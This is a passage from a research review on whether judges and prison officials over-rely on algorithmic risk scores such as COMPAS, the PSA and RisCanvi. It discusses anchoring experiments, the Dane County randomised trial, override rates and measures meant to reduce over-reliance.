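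The researchers explain anchoring by saying that a number makes some arguments easier to think of than others. Incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one. If anchoring works this way, a judge could explain her sentence honestly and still leave out what caused it. She would mention the earlier thefts, which are in the file, without realising that she might have dwelt on the shoplifter's remorse if the dice had shown a different number. This makes it plausible that judges don't notice the anchor's influence, but how easily an argument comes to mind doesn't measure what people believe influenced them.

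Other experiments also support the general finding that anchoring affects legal decisions. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found it among judges, and Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased* quotes an analysis in which the effects were somewhat weaker in criminal than in civil proceedings but followed a similar pattern. Offering a competing number reduced the effect of the first one somewhat, but not substantially. This work did not repeat the dice procedure, so the three-month gap is less certain than the general finding.

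Vaccaro and Waldo tested for anchoring on COMPAS scores. They showed lay people the profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with scores that the researchers had either lowered or raised by three points, within the limits of a 0 to 10 scale. Participants' own risk scores for the defendants averaged 3.88 when they saw the lowered scores and 5.96 when they saw the raised ones. The lowered and raised versions of a defendant's score differed by at most six points, so the roughly two-point gap between participants' averages was at least a third of the difference between the scores they were shown.

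In a separate experiment with 225 people, Vaccaro and Waldo had used the real scores and found no significant effect on accuracy. People predicted correctly in 54.2% of cases without the scores and 51.0% with them. The experiment with altered scores makes it unlikely that this was because people ignored COMPAS. Some participants who saw altered scores noticed their influence, saying they had used the score as a starting point or to verify their own decision.

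The dice experiment shows that a number can influence legal professionals without good reason, since a throw of the dice contains no information about a shoplifter and any movement towards it is a mistake. A risk score does contain some information about a defendant, so some movement towards it may be sensible. The experiment therefore can't show that a judge who moves towards a risk score has no good reason to do so.

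### How far risk scores move people

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how a score influenced people who saw it from the start. They had 554 lay people estimate the chance that defendants would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Some participants saw only a description of the defendant, and the others also saw an estimate from a statistical model about as accurate as instruments that courts use (AUC 0.67).

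Green and Chen used a version of the weight of advice to measure how much the score influenced participants' estimates for each defendant. This version replaces a participant's first judgement with the average estimate of the group that did not see the score. The influence averaged 0.61, which suggests that participants gave the score more weight than their own view.

An experiment the same year found a much smaller effect. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people to predict whether each of 50 defendants in the COMPAS data would commit a new crime within two years. Participants answered, saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. They knew that the program was right in 68% of cases. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%.

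The figure is low partly because 72% of the first predictions already matched the program's. Participants switched to the program's answer in 340 of the 1,458 disagreements (23%). That is still low compared with an influence of 0.61, but an estimate can move toward the program's score without changing the yes-or-no prediction. Someone whose estimate rises from 30% to 42% after seeing a score of 50% has moved more than halfway to that score and may still predict no new crime. People may also be reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to.

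Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that the advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime, since 260 of the changes went in that direction and 130 in the other. But their counts suggest that this was because most disagreements involved a participant who was more pessimistic than the program. Participants initially predicted a new crime in 48% of cases and the program in 32%. The advice reduced the disagreements in which only the participant predicted a crime from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%, and those in which only the program did from 309 to 229, or by 26%. Per disagreement, predictions of a new crime had at least as much effect as predictions of no new crime. The same program might therefore make a pessimistic group of judges more lenient and a lenient group harsher.

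In a follow-up, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make participants follow the program more, whether its early advice was mostly right or mostly wrong. But each group had 20 people, so the study could have detected only a large effect. In a third study, paying participants for correct predictions also made no difference to how much they followed the advice, but paying them to follow it did.

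People with a relevant professional background revised their estimates after seeing an algorithm's more often than online workers did in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024). The study tested a version of RisCanvi with weights estimated by logistic regression on 541 online workers and 68 students and professionals. Participants estimated the risk of violent recidivism in 11 cases adapted from prison records, and most could revise each estimate after seeing the algorithm's. Online workers revised 26% of their estimates. The 29 people with a background in criminology, social work or the prison system revised 37%, and the 25 data scientists revised 13%. These two groups were small, so the order might not hold in a larger study.

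Revised estimates were generally more accurate than first estimates. Among the 68 students and professionals, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Moving towards the algorithm therefore mostly helped them, and the large size of the shift is not enough to call it over-reliance.

Portela and colleagues also noticed that as participants worked through the cases, their first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's, even though they had not yet seen its answer for that case. They may have learned how the algorithm tends to rate people, or they may just have improved with practice. If they learned from the algorithm, the two-step procedure does not detect this influence, because it is already part of the first estimate. A person could also easily overlook it, since the estimate feels like her own.

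### What people can report about the score's influence

In a survey at the end of their study, Green and Chen asked participants who had seen the score how much it had influenced them, and compared the answers with the measured influence. Participants who reported more influence had generally been influenced more (p < 0.0001). This is evidence against the idea that people cannot tell at all how advice affects them.

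The relationship could still be weak, because with about 300 people in the group that saw the score, a correlation of roughly 0.22 would be enough to produce a p-value that small. More importantly, the test compares people with one another and doesn't measure how accurately they report the amount of influence. Suppose a score moves three people 20%, 40% and 60% of the way, and they report 10%, 20% and 30%. Their reports are perfectly correlated with the truth, but each of them has missed half of the effect. Green and Chen's result therefore leaves the second claim open, as does the correlation between self-reported reliance and following advice in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

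Participants' descriptions of their strategies also suggest that most knew they were using the score. Of the 156 who answered an optional question about this, 79 said they started from the score and adjusted, 58 said they formed their own view and then considered the score, ten said they simply followed it, and nine said they ignored it. The first claim would be best tested on people who said they ignored the score, but nine are far too few.

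Participants were much worse at judging whether the score's influence on them was justified. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do slightly worse. People can know that they rely on a score without knowing whether they should, and the evidence for this problem is better than the evidence that they don't notice the score's influence.

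People's behaviour can also reflect a system's accuracy better than what they say about it. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, had over 400 people play a game in which they drilled for oil on a map while a system suggested places to drill. Players' reliance on the system matched its accuracy, but their answers to an acceptance questionnaire varied less with accuracy than their reliance did. They seem to have adjusted to the system's quality without being fully able to report it. However, they had an advantage over judges because they saw the yield after every attempt.

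Green and Chen found that risk scores higher than people's unaided estimates influenced them more when the defendant was Black, an effect that people would have great difficulty noticing. People moved 68% of the way toward these higher scores for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 25 percentage points. When the score was lower than their estimates, its influence was about the same for both groups. Part of the difference came from previous convictions, which made participants more willing to accept a high score even though the model had already counted them. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) also found that higher scores had more influence for Black defendants, among participants who had recorded a first prediction.

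High scores raised the average risk estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a small gap that chance could explain (p = 0.076). But a participant sees one defendant at a time, so she can't tell whether she would have resisted the same score for someone else. In Green and Chen's second experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), 4.4% of the 1,156 people who judged defendants said they had considered race and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it, but neither group could have checked this against their own answers.

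### Advice that people reject and still move towards

Wrong advice can affect people who do not accept it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiment on RisCanvi's screen, where staff confirm or modify the risk level. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases but contradicted the statements in the third.

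One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgement when the rating was no longer on the screen. The other group gave a judgement before seeing the rating. In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it chose the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

Yet only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, because they could also choose "medium". In the group that judged first, 49 of 74 people were right before they saw the rating and 32 were right afterwards. Ten ended up agreeing with the AI, and the remaining 32 chose "medium". A researcher who defined over-reliance as accepting wrong advice would count only the ten and miss most of the damage.

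The rating probably also influenced some of the people who rejected it. In the group that saw the rating first, 15 of 76 people accepted it. Even if all 15 would otherwise have been right, they would account for only 20 of the 29 percentage points between the groups. But the groups were small, and the true difference could be as low as 14 points, in which case the people who accepted the rating could account for all of it.

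Participants who pressed "modify" but still moved towards the AI's rating may well have shown the third kind of unawareness. They saw that the rating was wrong and corrected it, and they may have thought that this dealt with the problem. But Agudo and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt influenced, and some may have chosen "medium" deliberately because the witnesses' testimony conflicted with the AI's rating.

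In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. The averages below are for judgements people made without the AI's rating on the screen.

| Witness statements | AI's rating | Judged before seeing the rating | Judged after seeing the rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Innocent | Wrong (high) | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilty | Wrong (low) | 79.8 | 70.8 |
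| Innocent | Right (low) | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilty | Right (high) | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong ratings moved the average by nine or ten points, about half a standard deviation. Correct ratings moved it by two to four points. Neither of these smaller differences was significant on its own, although a combined test suggests that correct ratings helped slightly (p = 0.022). The researchers had chosen cases that people could easily solve alone, which left little room for correct ratings to help but makes the effect of the wrong ones more worrying.

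### From influence to unnoticed over-reliance

The argument from these experiments to unconscious over-reliance has three premises:

1. Seeing a score changes people's judgements.
2. This also happens when the score is wrong, so some people accept a wrong score that they would otherwise have rejected.
3. These people do not know that the score moved them, underestimate how far it did, or wrongly believe that they checked it.

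The first premise rests on direct measurement. Green and Chen, Vaccaro and Waldo, and Agudo and colleagues randomly assigned what people saw and when, so the differences between groups are evidence of the advice's effect. The size of the effect varies greatly with the procedure, but its existence is not in serious doubt.

Researchers have tested the second premise too, though mostly in lay people. In Vaccaro and Waldo's study, altered scores shifted people's estimates, and in Agudo and colleagues' study, wrong ratings led people to abandon correct verdicts. People moved towards wrong advice more often than they accepted it outright. The number of wrong decisions that result therefore depends on where people set their cut-offs, and a judge who has to choose between release and detention cannot choose "medium".

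The evidence that decision-makers do not notice an algorithm's influence is almost all indirect. Green and Chen's survey is the only direct test among these experiments, and its result suggests some awareness, at least in that people who were influenced more reported more influence. Anchoring research suggests how a judge could mistake the source of her own reasons, but does not show that judges do so. Portela and colleagues found that people's confidence barely changed when they revised their estimates, which could mean that they did not notice the influence or, equally, that they thought the algorithm's advice was reasonable.

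The phrase "without noticing" can make unnoticed reliance look easier to infer than it is, because it can also describe failing to notice that the advice is wrong. People who follow wrong advice generally miss the error, since most of them would reject the advice if they saw it. This is true of nearly all over-reliance, including that of a judge who says openly that she always follows the score. Her missing the error therefore does not show whether she knows that the score determined her decision.

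### When moving towards the score is reasonable

The main objection is to the second premise. A score that is right more often than not contains information, so a sensible person should move her estimate towards it. She will sometimes move towards a wrong score, because she can't tell in advance which scores are wrong. On this view, the behaviour observed in the experiments is ordinary learning from evidence, mislabelled as a bias.

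Two of the recidivism experiments give strong evidence that participants, if they made a mistake on average, relied on the advice too little. Green and Chen rewarded participants for accurate estimates, on a scale where a perfect prediction earns 1. Participants averaged 0.756 without the model's risk score and 0.786 with it, and the model itself averaged 0.807. Participants who moved 61% of the way to the risk score would have done better by moving all the way. Judging by the accuracy figures of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the program was right in about 64% of its disagreements with participants. Participants should therefore have switched in most of these cases, but they switched in 23%.

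Even the shift in Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, where participants' estimates of guilt rose from 18 to 28, could be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is an 18% chance that a defendant is guilty, and then learns that an AI which is right two times in three rates guilt as likely. If the AI has information she lacks, the odds of guilt double, and the probability rises to about 31%. Participants did not know the AI's accuracy and may not have thought in probabilities, but the size of the shift alone doesn't prove that they were irrational.

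Good use of advice requires more than moving a suitable distance on average. People should move less when the case gives them grounds to think the advice is wrong. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment the witness statements gave such grounds, yet people moved further towards wrong ratings than towards right ones. Part of the difference arises because someone who already puts guilt at 19 can't go much lower. But the calculation that takes 18 up to 31 after a wrong rating would also take 19 down to 10 after a right one, and participants went down only to 17. That is about a quarter of the justified change, whereas they made most of the justified change after a wrong rating.

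The other results on this point are mixed. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, between 53% and 68% of the switches to the program's answer were correct, depending on how the few changes in the other direction turned out. Switching at random would have been correct 64% of the time, so there is no clear sign that people recognised good advice. Similarly, in the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, readers of text explanations switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. Professionals did better in Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), which studied agency staff who screened calls about child maltreatment while a software glitch gave some cases wrong scores. Decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, but staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score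 with the caller's account and other records, whereas participants in most experiments have a few lines of text.

The objection also depends on the score being new information. A pretrial score is calculated largely from age and criminal record, which the judge already has. The score does add information about how such facts have related to outcomes in thousands of earlier cases. But if she raises her estimate because of a man's convictions, and then raises it again because of a score that is high for the same reason, she has counted the convictions twice. Green and Chen found signs of this double counting, as participants went above the model's estimate more often for people with longer records.

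A judge may shift her estimate towards a score by the right amount without noticing. The shift does not make her estimate worse, but she may misjudge how well supported it is. If she reads a score of 5, decides that the man is dangerous and believes she relied on the file alone, the score will look to her like independent confirmation. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the program agreed with their first prediction than when it did not. Unlike the judge, those participants had made their first prediction before they saw the program's.

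## Risk scores in use in courts and prisons

Judges and prison staff have a queue of cases to get through and may fear bad press, unlike lay people who judge old cases in an online experiment. Field studies differ on how closely these officials follow risk scores. Judges in several American courts often depart from the scores, while officials in Catalonia reportedly almost never change the risk level that RisCanvi gives a prisoner.

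### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory by law, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied what judges did afterwards. The detention rate fell slightly, but this effect faded as judges returned to their earlier practice, according to an opinion article in The Hill. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. It also reported that nobody oversees how Kentucky's judges use the scores and that judges face no penalty for ignoring them.

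Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black, according to The Intercept's summary of the study. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Part of the gap could arise because defendants with the same risk label can face different charges. A court's overall override rate would not show the gap.

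Virginia began giving judges a risk score for felony sentencing in 2002. According to Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) in *Building a Better Lawyer*, the state wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Judges kept their discretion. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but that there was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

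These two findings are compatible because the score changed who received long sentences but hardly changed the totals. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky.

Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations systematically. According to Nielsen and colleagues, they were more lenient than the score suggested towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants. Youth usually raises a risk score, because young people are arrested again more often, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac take the pattern as a sign that judges had aims other than the one behind the recommendations. If so, not every such departure is under-reliance. A judge who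 gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may fully believe the prediction and reject only what the state wanted her to do with it. Leniency towards young defendants doesn't explain the harsher treatment of Black defendants.

Other American courts had different results. In January 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from no risk assessments to assessments for 75% of defendants. Nielsen and colleagues report that Sloan and colleagues compared cases before and after the change and found more release without money bail, less detention and no widening of racial gaps. According to the article in The Hill, detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after a reform that included risk assessment, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio.

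Such before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because courts often adopt a score together with other reforms. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, summarised by Nielsen and colleagues, covered 22 studies and more than 1.4 million people. It found that risk assessment was associated with slightly fewer restrictive placements, such as detention. When the reviewers removed the 11 studies with a serious risk of bias, the effect was no longer significant, and its direction varied across the remaining studies.

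### Catalonia's 3.2 per cent

Agudo and colleagues, citing Saura and Aragó (2021), write that officials disagree with the RisCanvi algorithm only 3.2% of the time. They also cite a 2015 report on its performance, in which only 18% of the prisoners classified as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials probably don't know the second figure, because the program does not display it.

Together, the two figures suggest over-reliance but do not establish it. If officials accept nearly every "high" rating, and 82 of every 100 people with that rating do not reoffend, they accept many ratings that turn out wrong. But the 96.8% agreement rate does not show how often officials defer to RisCanvi, because they may have reached the same judgement on their own. If their own first judgements would have matched RisCanvi in 95% of cases, they would need to give way in only 36% of disagreements to reach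 96.8%. If their first judgements would have matched in 70% of cases, they would need to give way in 89% of disagreements, which is the kind of deference critics fear.

Another reason officials might agree with RisCanvi independently is that prison staff enter the risk factors themselves, so the risk level already reflects their own judgement. An official who finds the result odd can also review her answers before confirming it, and any change she makes affects the result without counting as a disagreement.

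The overall rate also combines ratings that matter a great deal with ratings that few people would dispute. Suppose one prisoner in five would return to prison after release. By Dribia's figures, the complete scale rated 19% of reoffenders and 6% of the others as high risk, so about 9 prisoners in 100 would be rated high. If officials made all 3.2 changes per 100 prisoners to high ratings, they would have overturned more than a third of those ratings. If they changed only low ratings, they would have accepted every rating that could keep someone in prison. The Catalan government would have to publish the rate separately for each risk level and direction of change to show which ratings officials changed.

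Even that would not show what officials would have decided without RisCanvi. To find out, the prison service would have to withhold the score in some cases, as a court in Wisconsin did.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at an arrested person's first hearing chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which is a signed promise that requires no deposit. This choice does not fully determine who is released. Some people pay their bail and leave, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, has asked the jail to hold them.

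Starting in 2017, researchers at Harvard ran the first randomised trial of the PSA there. They randomised by case, so that in about half the cases the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, and in the rest the same judge decided without them. The researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it.

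*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. When the judge was not given the PSA, decisions still matched its recommendation in slightly under 70% of cases. When the judge was given the PSA, agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher (standard error 2.0).

These figures give a rough switch rate for a real court. Showing the recommendation removed, on net, nearly a fifth of the disagreements, with a margin of error from about 6% to 32%. This reduction is close to the 23% of disagreements in which lay people switched in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Someone who saw only the cases with the PSA would have found that the judge agreed with it about three-quarters of the time, and might have credited the PSA with most of that agreement.

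### How to compare decisions when outcomes are missing

The trial's harder question was whether the recommendation improved the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as an error if the person would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the person is arrested again. Court records reveal only the second kind of error, because they don't show what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

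Random assignment gets round this. The invented figures below ignore chance differences between the groups.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

N is the number of people in each group who would not be arrested if released on a signature bond. It is unknown, but it is the same in both groups because the researchers assigned the cases at random. With the PSA hidden, 560 of these people received a signature bond and the other N − 560 received bail needlessly. With the PSA shown, 550 received a signature bond and N − 550 received bail needlessly, which is 10 more whatever N is. In this example, showing the PSA also prevented 10 missed arrests, so the total number of errors was the same in both groups, though that total is unknown.

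The method assumes that the PSA affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant his score was high and he behaved better as a result, the calculation would be wrong. The method also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not change how the judge decides the next.

The trial did not include a judge who always followed the recommendation, so the comparison with the score alone is less exact. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the judge gave a signature bond to 150 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. Of those 150 people, 40 were arrested again and 110 were not. The judge also set bail for 100 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and their outcomes are unknown.

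Following the PSA would have meant 110 needless bails in the group of 150, but it would have avoided any needless bails among the 100. Even if all 100 of the judge's bails were needless, the PSA would have produced ten more needless bails than the judge did. Whether the PSA would have reduced missed arrests is unknown, because it would have prevented 40 but added between 0 and 100. Counting both kinds of error, the PSA could have made anywhere from 30 fewer errors than the judge to 170 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such best and worst cases and narrow them using information from both halves of the trial.

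### What the trial found

Showing the judge the PSA had no significant effect on the share of wrong decisions, missed arrests or needless bails. The judge also did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise and conclude that the PSA had little to no effect on the accuracy of decisions. They did not run an equivalence test, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

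The PSA alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge, while the difference in missed arrests was generally not significant. The judge was preferable if one considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Below that ratio the evidence was ambiguous, and no weighting between 0.01 and 100 favoured the PSA alone.

Two things may help explain why this result differs from the experiments in which algorithms predicted reoffending better than people. The judge may have known things about the case that the PSA leaves out. The matrix that turns scores into recommendations may also have contributed, because Dane County's matrix tended to be harsher than its judge. A more lenient matrix would have produced fewer needless bail recommendations from the same scores, so the result is evidence about the recommendations more than about how well the PSA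 ranks people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older, openly available language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its choices would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's in every group they examined. Llama 3 had only the few facts that go into the PSA, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

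The researchers then looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag. This would have prevented only about one error in 100 cases.

They present all these results to illustrate their method, because the data are interim and cover around 40% of the cases in the trial. Their definition of an error also counts bail as the right decision for a man who would be arrested again whether he was released on a signature bond or paid bail, even though bail would not have prevented the arrest.

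A second trial of the PSA, in Polk County, Iowa, had a different result. Danser and colleagues report in a 2023 working paper, summarised by Nielsen and colleagues, that the PSA changed judges' decisions in both directions, some towards release without a money bond and others towards a high one. They found no measurable change in new offences, and missed court dates may have become more common.

### One judge, half the cases

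Only one judge took part in the Dane County trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* points out that this judge saw the PSA in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones, and argues that such an arrangement may itself affect how much a judge uses a score. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who gets the score for only half of her defendants may ignore it so that she can decide every case in the same way.

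The paper's simple model of this assumes that a judge follows the recommendations only if the share of her cases that carry a score passes some threshold. If her threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find no effect, but she would follow every recommendation once the court provided the score in every case. The Dane County judge did agree more with the PSA when it was visible, so this all-or-nothing model doesn't fit that judge if the threshold is well above one half, though a gradual version might.

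The same paper also describes one way a trial could overstate the effect. A judge may be able to act on only so many "high risk" warnings, for instance because the county can supervise only so many people. Using the score in every case instead of half would roughly double the number of warnings she sees, and she might heed a smaller share of them. Both models are assumptions, and nobody has shown that either describes real judges. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a score would have the same effect in every case as it had in half of them.

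The effect of a risk score can also change as judges keep using it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that trials usually mix together. Suppose judges who have never used a score make 30 errors in 100 cases, judges who see one for the first time make 25, and judges who have used one for a year make 33.

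- The immediate effect is 25 − 30 = −5 errors.
- The habituation effect is 33 − 25 = +8 errors, perhaps because the judges have stopped checking.
- The global effect, which a court choosing whether to adopt the score most needs to know, is the sum of these, +3 errors.
- The skilling effect concerns judges who lose the score after a year. If they now make 34 errors, it is 34 − 30 = +4, which suggests that they have lost some of their own skill.

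A score could thus look beneficial in a short trial but do harm in the long run. Randomising individual cases, as in Dane County, adds another problem. After the first weeks, the judge has already used the score in other cases, so the cases without it no longer represent a court that never had one. Wang and Baiocchi simulated three patterns of behaviour (growing automation bias, growing weariness with alerts, and gradual learning of when to trust the advice) and showed that such trials give biased results. They propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases, so that some always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design would require many judges.

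In one review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data by Imai and colleagues found no evidence that decisions depended on earlier cases, though they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak. The fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia look like habituation, with judges using the score less over time. But judges can also leave and policies can change over several years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

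### What professionals say about algorithms

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) compared attitudes and behaviour in 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% had been paralegals and 29% had worked in law enforcement. Only about 3%, fewer than 30 people, were judges.

In the main experiment, participants read short profiles of eight defendants from the COMPAS data and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to a survey of 286 people like the participant, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past cases. The estimate was the same whatever the stated source, so any difference in its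 influence came from the label.

Participants mostly kept to their own views, and 79% gave the advice less than half the weight. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. However, the distance between the final estimate and the advice did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the judge. There was no sign that lawyers, paralegals and police responded differently, and too few judges took part to test them separately.

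After the task, participants explained why they had or had not trusted the advice. One wrote "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another wrote "Algorithms are good" but had given its forecasts no weight. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that stated trust and behaviour are disconnected.

Their evidence for this is weaker than the examples suggest. They do not report a correlation between each person's stated trust and the weight that person gave the advice, and there would be a few striking exceptions even if the two were closely related. When they analysed the tone of all the comments on the recidivism task, participants were slightly more positive about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey. Participants also gave the algorithm the most weight, so on average what they said matched what they did. Negative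 comments were more prominent when the researchers asked generally about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing. People may answer differently about algorithms in general than about a particular forecast.

The type of decision mattered too. In a second experiment, participants imagined they were judges deciding whether to grant police a search warrant. A facial recognition match and an eyewitness each raised support for the warrant by about 5% compared with an anonymous informant. In a third experiment, the advice was a two-year sentence for a drug offence with a guideline range of 5 to 15 years. Participants stayed closer to this advice when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or another judge. People who are willing to use an algorithm's forecast may not be willing to follow its advice on sentencing.

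### Eight judges who already used the PSA

In *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight state judges from two US states who used the PSA at work and had an average of 16 years on the bench. The judges thought aloud while making release decisions about invented defendants based on real Iowa cases. They first saw the PSA's recommendation and made a decision. They then saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as having one fewer conviction.

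The explanations were meant to show how sensitive the PSA is to changes in a defendant's record. If one old missed court date changes the recommendation from "release" to "electronic monitoring", a judge might look into that missed date or trust the recommendation less. At first, all eight judges misread the hypothetical changes as new facts about the defendant, and some changed their decisions because of this. In a real hearing, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone for a conviction they don't have. Once the judges understood the explanations, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual person. Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges more training, with the same result.

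One judge said that after the explanation he would do the same thing and "just even be more firmly convinced I was right". The explanation gave him no reason to be more certain, but a satisfaction survey could easily count his response as a benefit. Another judge could imagine using the explanations if a small change in the facts caused a large jump in the recommendation, so they may help some judges. With eight judges and about four cases each, the study can show how judges misunderstand an explanation but not how often explanations change decisions.

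The interviews also give reason to doubt judges' accounts of their own reliance. One judge said he relied mostly on the details of the case, but then said he follows the recommendation when it is at either extreme. Another considered the details most important but said he tends to follow the recommendation for consistency if it is not far from his own view. A third had been asked during training to follow the PSA so that researchers could assess how well it worked. In that judge's court, a high agreement rate would partly reflect compliance with this request, even though the PSA's developers say judges are free to depart from its recommendations.

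### Why Kentucky and Catalonia might differ

Some of the contrast between Catalonia and Kentucky may come from what each system records. A Catalan official departs from RisCanvi by changing the risk level. If she confirms that a prisoner is high risk but still supports his request for leave, the 3.2% would not include her decision. A Kentucky judge departs by setting bail against the recommendation, even if he accepts the risk level. If Kentucky counted only judges who disputed the score itself, its override rate might be low too.

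Institutions probably explain part of the rest. RisCanvi's screen makes confirming the level the obvious default, while in Kentucky ignoring the score brings no penalty. Requiring people to justify departures from the advice should raise agreement, whether or not the advice is right, because following it is then less work. None of the studies above compares otherwise similar courts with and without such a rule. The nearest test is the laboratory experiment by Agudo and colleagues, but it varied when people saw the rating, not whether they had to give reasons. Lay people did worse with a wrong rating when they saw it before making their own judgement.

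Fear of blame could push judges in either direction. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large US criminal courts, found that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive conditions while they faced heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. On this account, a judge cites a high score when it supports a decision that protects her from blame and ignores a low one. But when the judge in Dane County departed from the recommendations, it was usually towards leniency, so fear of blame can't fully explain that judge's decisions.

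The effect of workload is equally unclear. A busy judge may follow the score or never find time to read it. The interviews support the idea that caseload matters, but they cannot show how judges would have decided with fewer cases.

Differences within the United States suggest that local arrangements matter more than nationality. Detention fell in Travis County and rose in Lucas County after both introduced risk scores for the same kind of decision. *Judging Risk* found that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessment and are divided over its use in sentencing, and notes that criminal justice has no detailed rules on how judges should use it. Without such rules, each court or judge decides how much a score counts. If courts later require judges to explain departures from the score, they could introduce the rule at different times, in random order, so that researchers could compare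 judges who already have to explain their departures with judges who do not yet have to.

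## Measures meant to reduce over-reliance

Requiring judges to explain departures from a risk score could make over-reliance worse, but researchers have tested several measures meant to reduce it. A good measure helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, since one that only makes them more sceptical will also lead them to reject correct advice.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued that people over-rely on AI advice partly because they seldom stop to reason about it. They adopted a technique from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. They tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion.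 In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they requested it.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these versions than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the least favourable ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the same design may not help everyone in a court.

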